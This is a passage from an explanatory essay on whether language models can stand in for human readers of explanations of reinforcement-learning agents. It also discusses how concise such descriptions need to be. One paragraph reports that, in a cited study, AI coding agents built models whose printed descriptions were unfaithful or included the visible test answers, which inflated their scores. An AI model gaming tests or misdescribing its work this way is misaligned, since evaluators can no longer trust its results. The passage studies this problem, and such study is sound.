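The same shortcut is likely with reinforcement learning agents. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that language models could predict agents only to a limited extent, and that the models' beliefs about optimal behaviour could influence their answers. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a better model may have stronger expectations about good play. Without any explanation, such a model would predict the best corridor agent perfectly but fail to predict the faulty agent's mistakes. Kim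 and colleagues chose agents with unusual preferences for this reason.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model makes mistakes, adding as a check an explanation that only leaks the answer, and using several language models as readers. For the faulty corridor agent, the most useful questions would be about cells 6 to 9 without the key, where knowing how to open the door doesn't help.

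Language models may not learn from explanations the way people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against using them in place of human participants in psychology studies, though it acknowledges that their answers match people's in a variety of experiments. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of testing both people and language models on the prediction task, before and after they see the explanations. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a language-model reader is a proxy that researchers should validate with people for the kind of explanation and task being studied.

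### Do language models need short descriptions?

A language model can also be the intended reader. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent 467 kinds of predictive model for tables of data, each of which prints a description of itself. A language model then read only the description and answered questions about that predictive model, such as what it would predict for a given input or which inputs it ignored.

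Short descriptions did best. Many of the successful models had a fixed size limit, such as a tree depth of two, while models whose descriptions grew with the data scored worst. This suggests that conciseness helps language models as well as people, at least when they have to work from text alone. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what people would find readable.

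Some of the models' printed descriptions also became easier to read but less faithful to the models. One model calculated its predictions with bent lines but printed a single slope for each input, so its description was simpler than the model. Others printed the answers to the test questions that the coding agents could see, and their scores fell on 157 questions that the researchers had held back.

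A language model that can run code may not need a concise interpretation. If someone gave it the corridor network's 82 numbers, which are no help to a person, it could calculate the agent's move in every state and predict every action correctly. Once the reader can run the agent, testing whether the reader can predict the next action no longer distinguishes an interpretation from a copy of the network.

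Researchers could limit the length of the description or forbid the reader to run code. They could also ask questions that a single run can't answer, such as whether the agent eventually opens the door from every starting point. In the corridor, a program could try every starting point, but in a task with billions of states, the reader would need a description that covers many states at once.

How short the description has to be also depends on who acts on it. If a language model monitors an agent and can stop it, a decision tree with a million tests may be acceptable. If an inspector has to decide whether to approve the agent, the language model must report what it found in the tree. That report is a new interpretation, which has to be short enough for the inspector to read and has to be checked separately against the agent.
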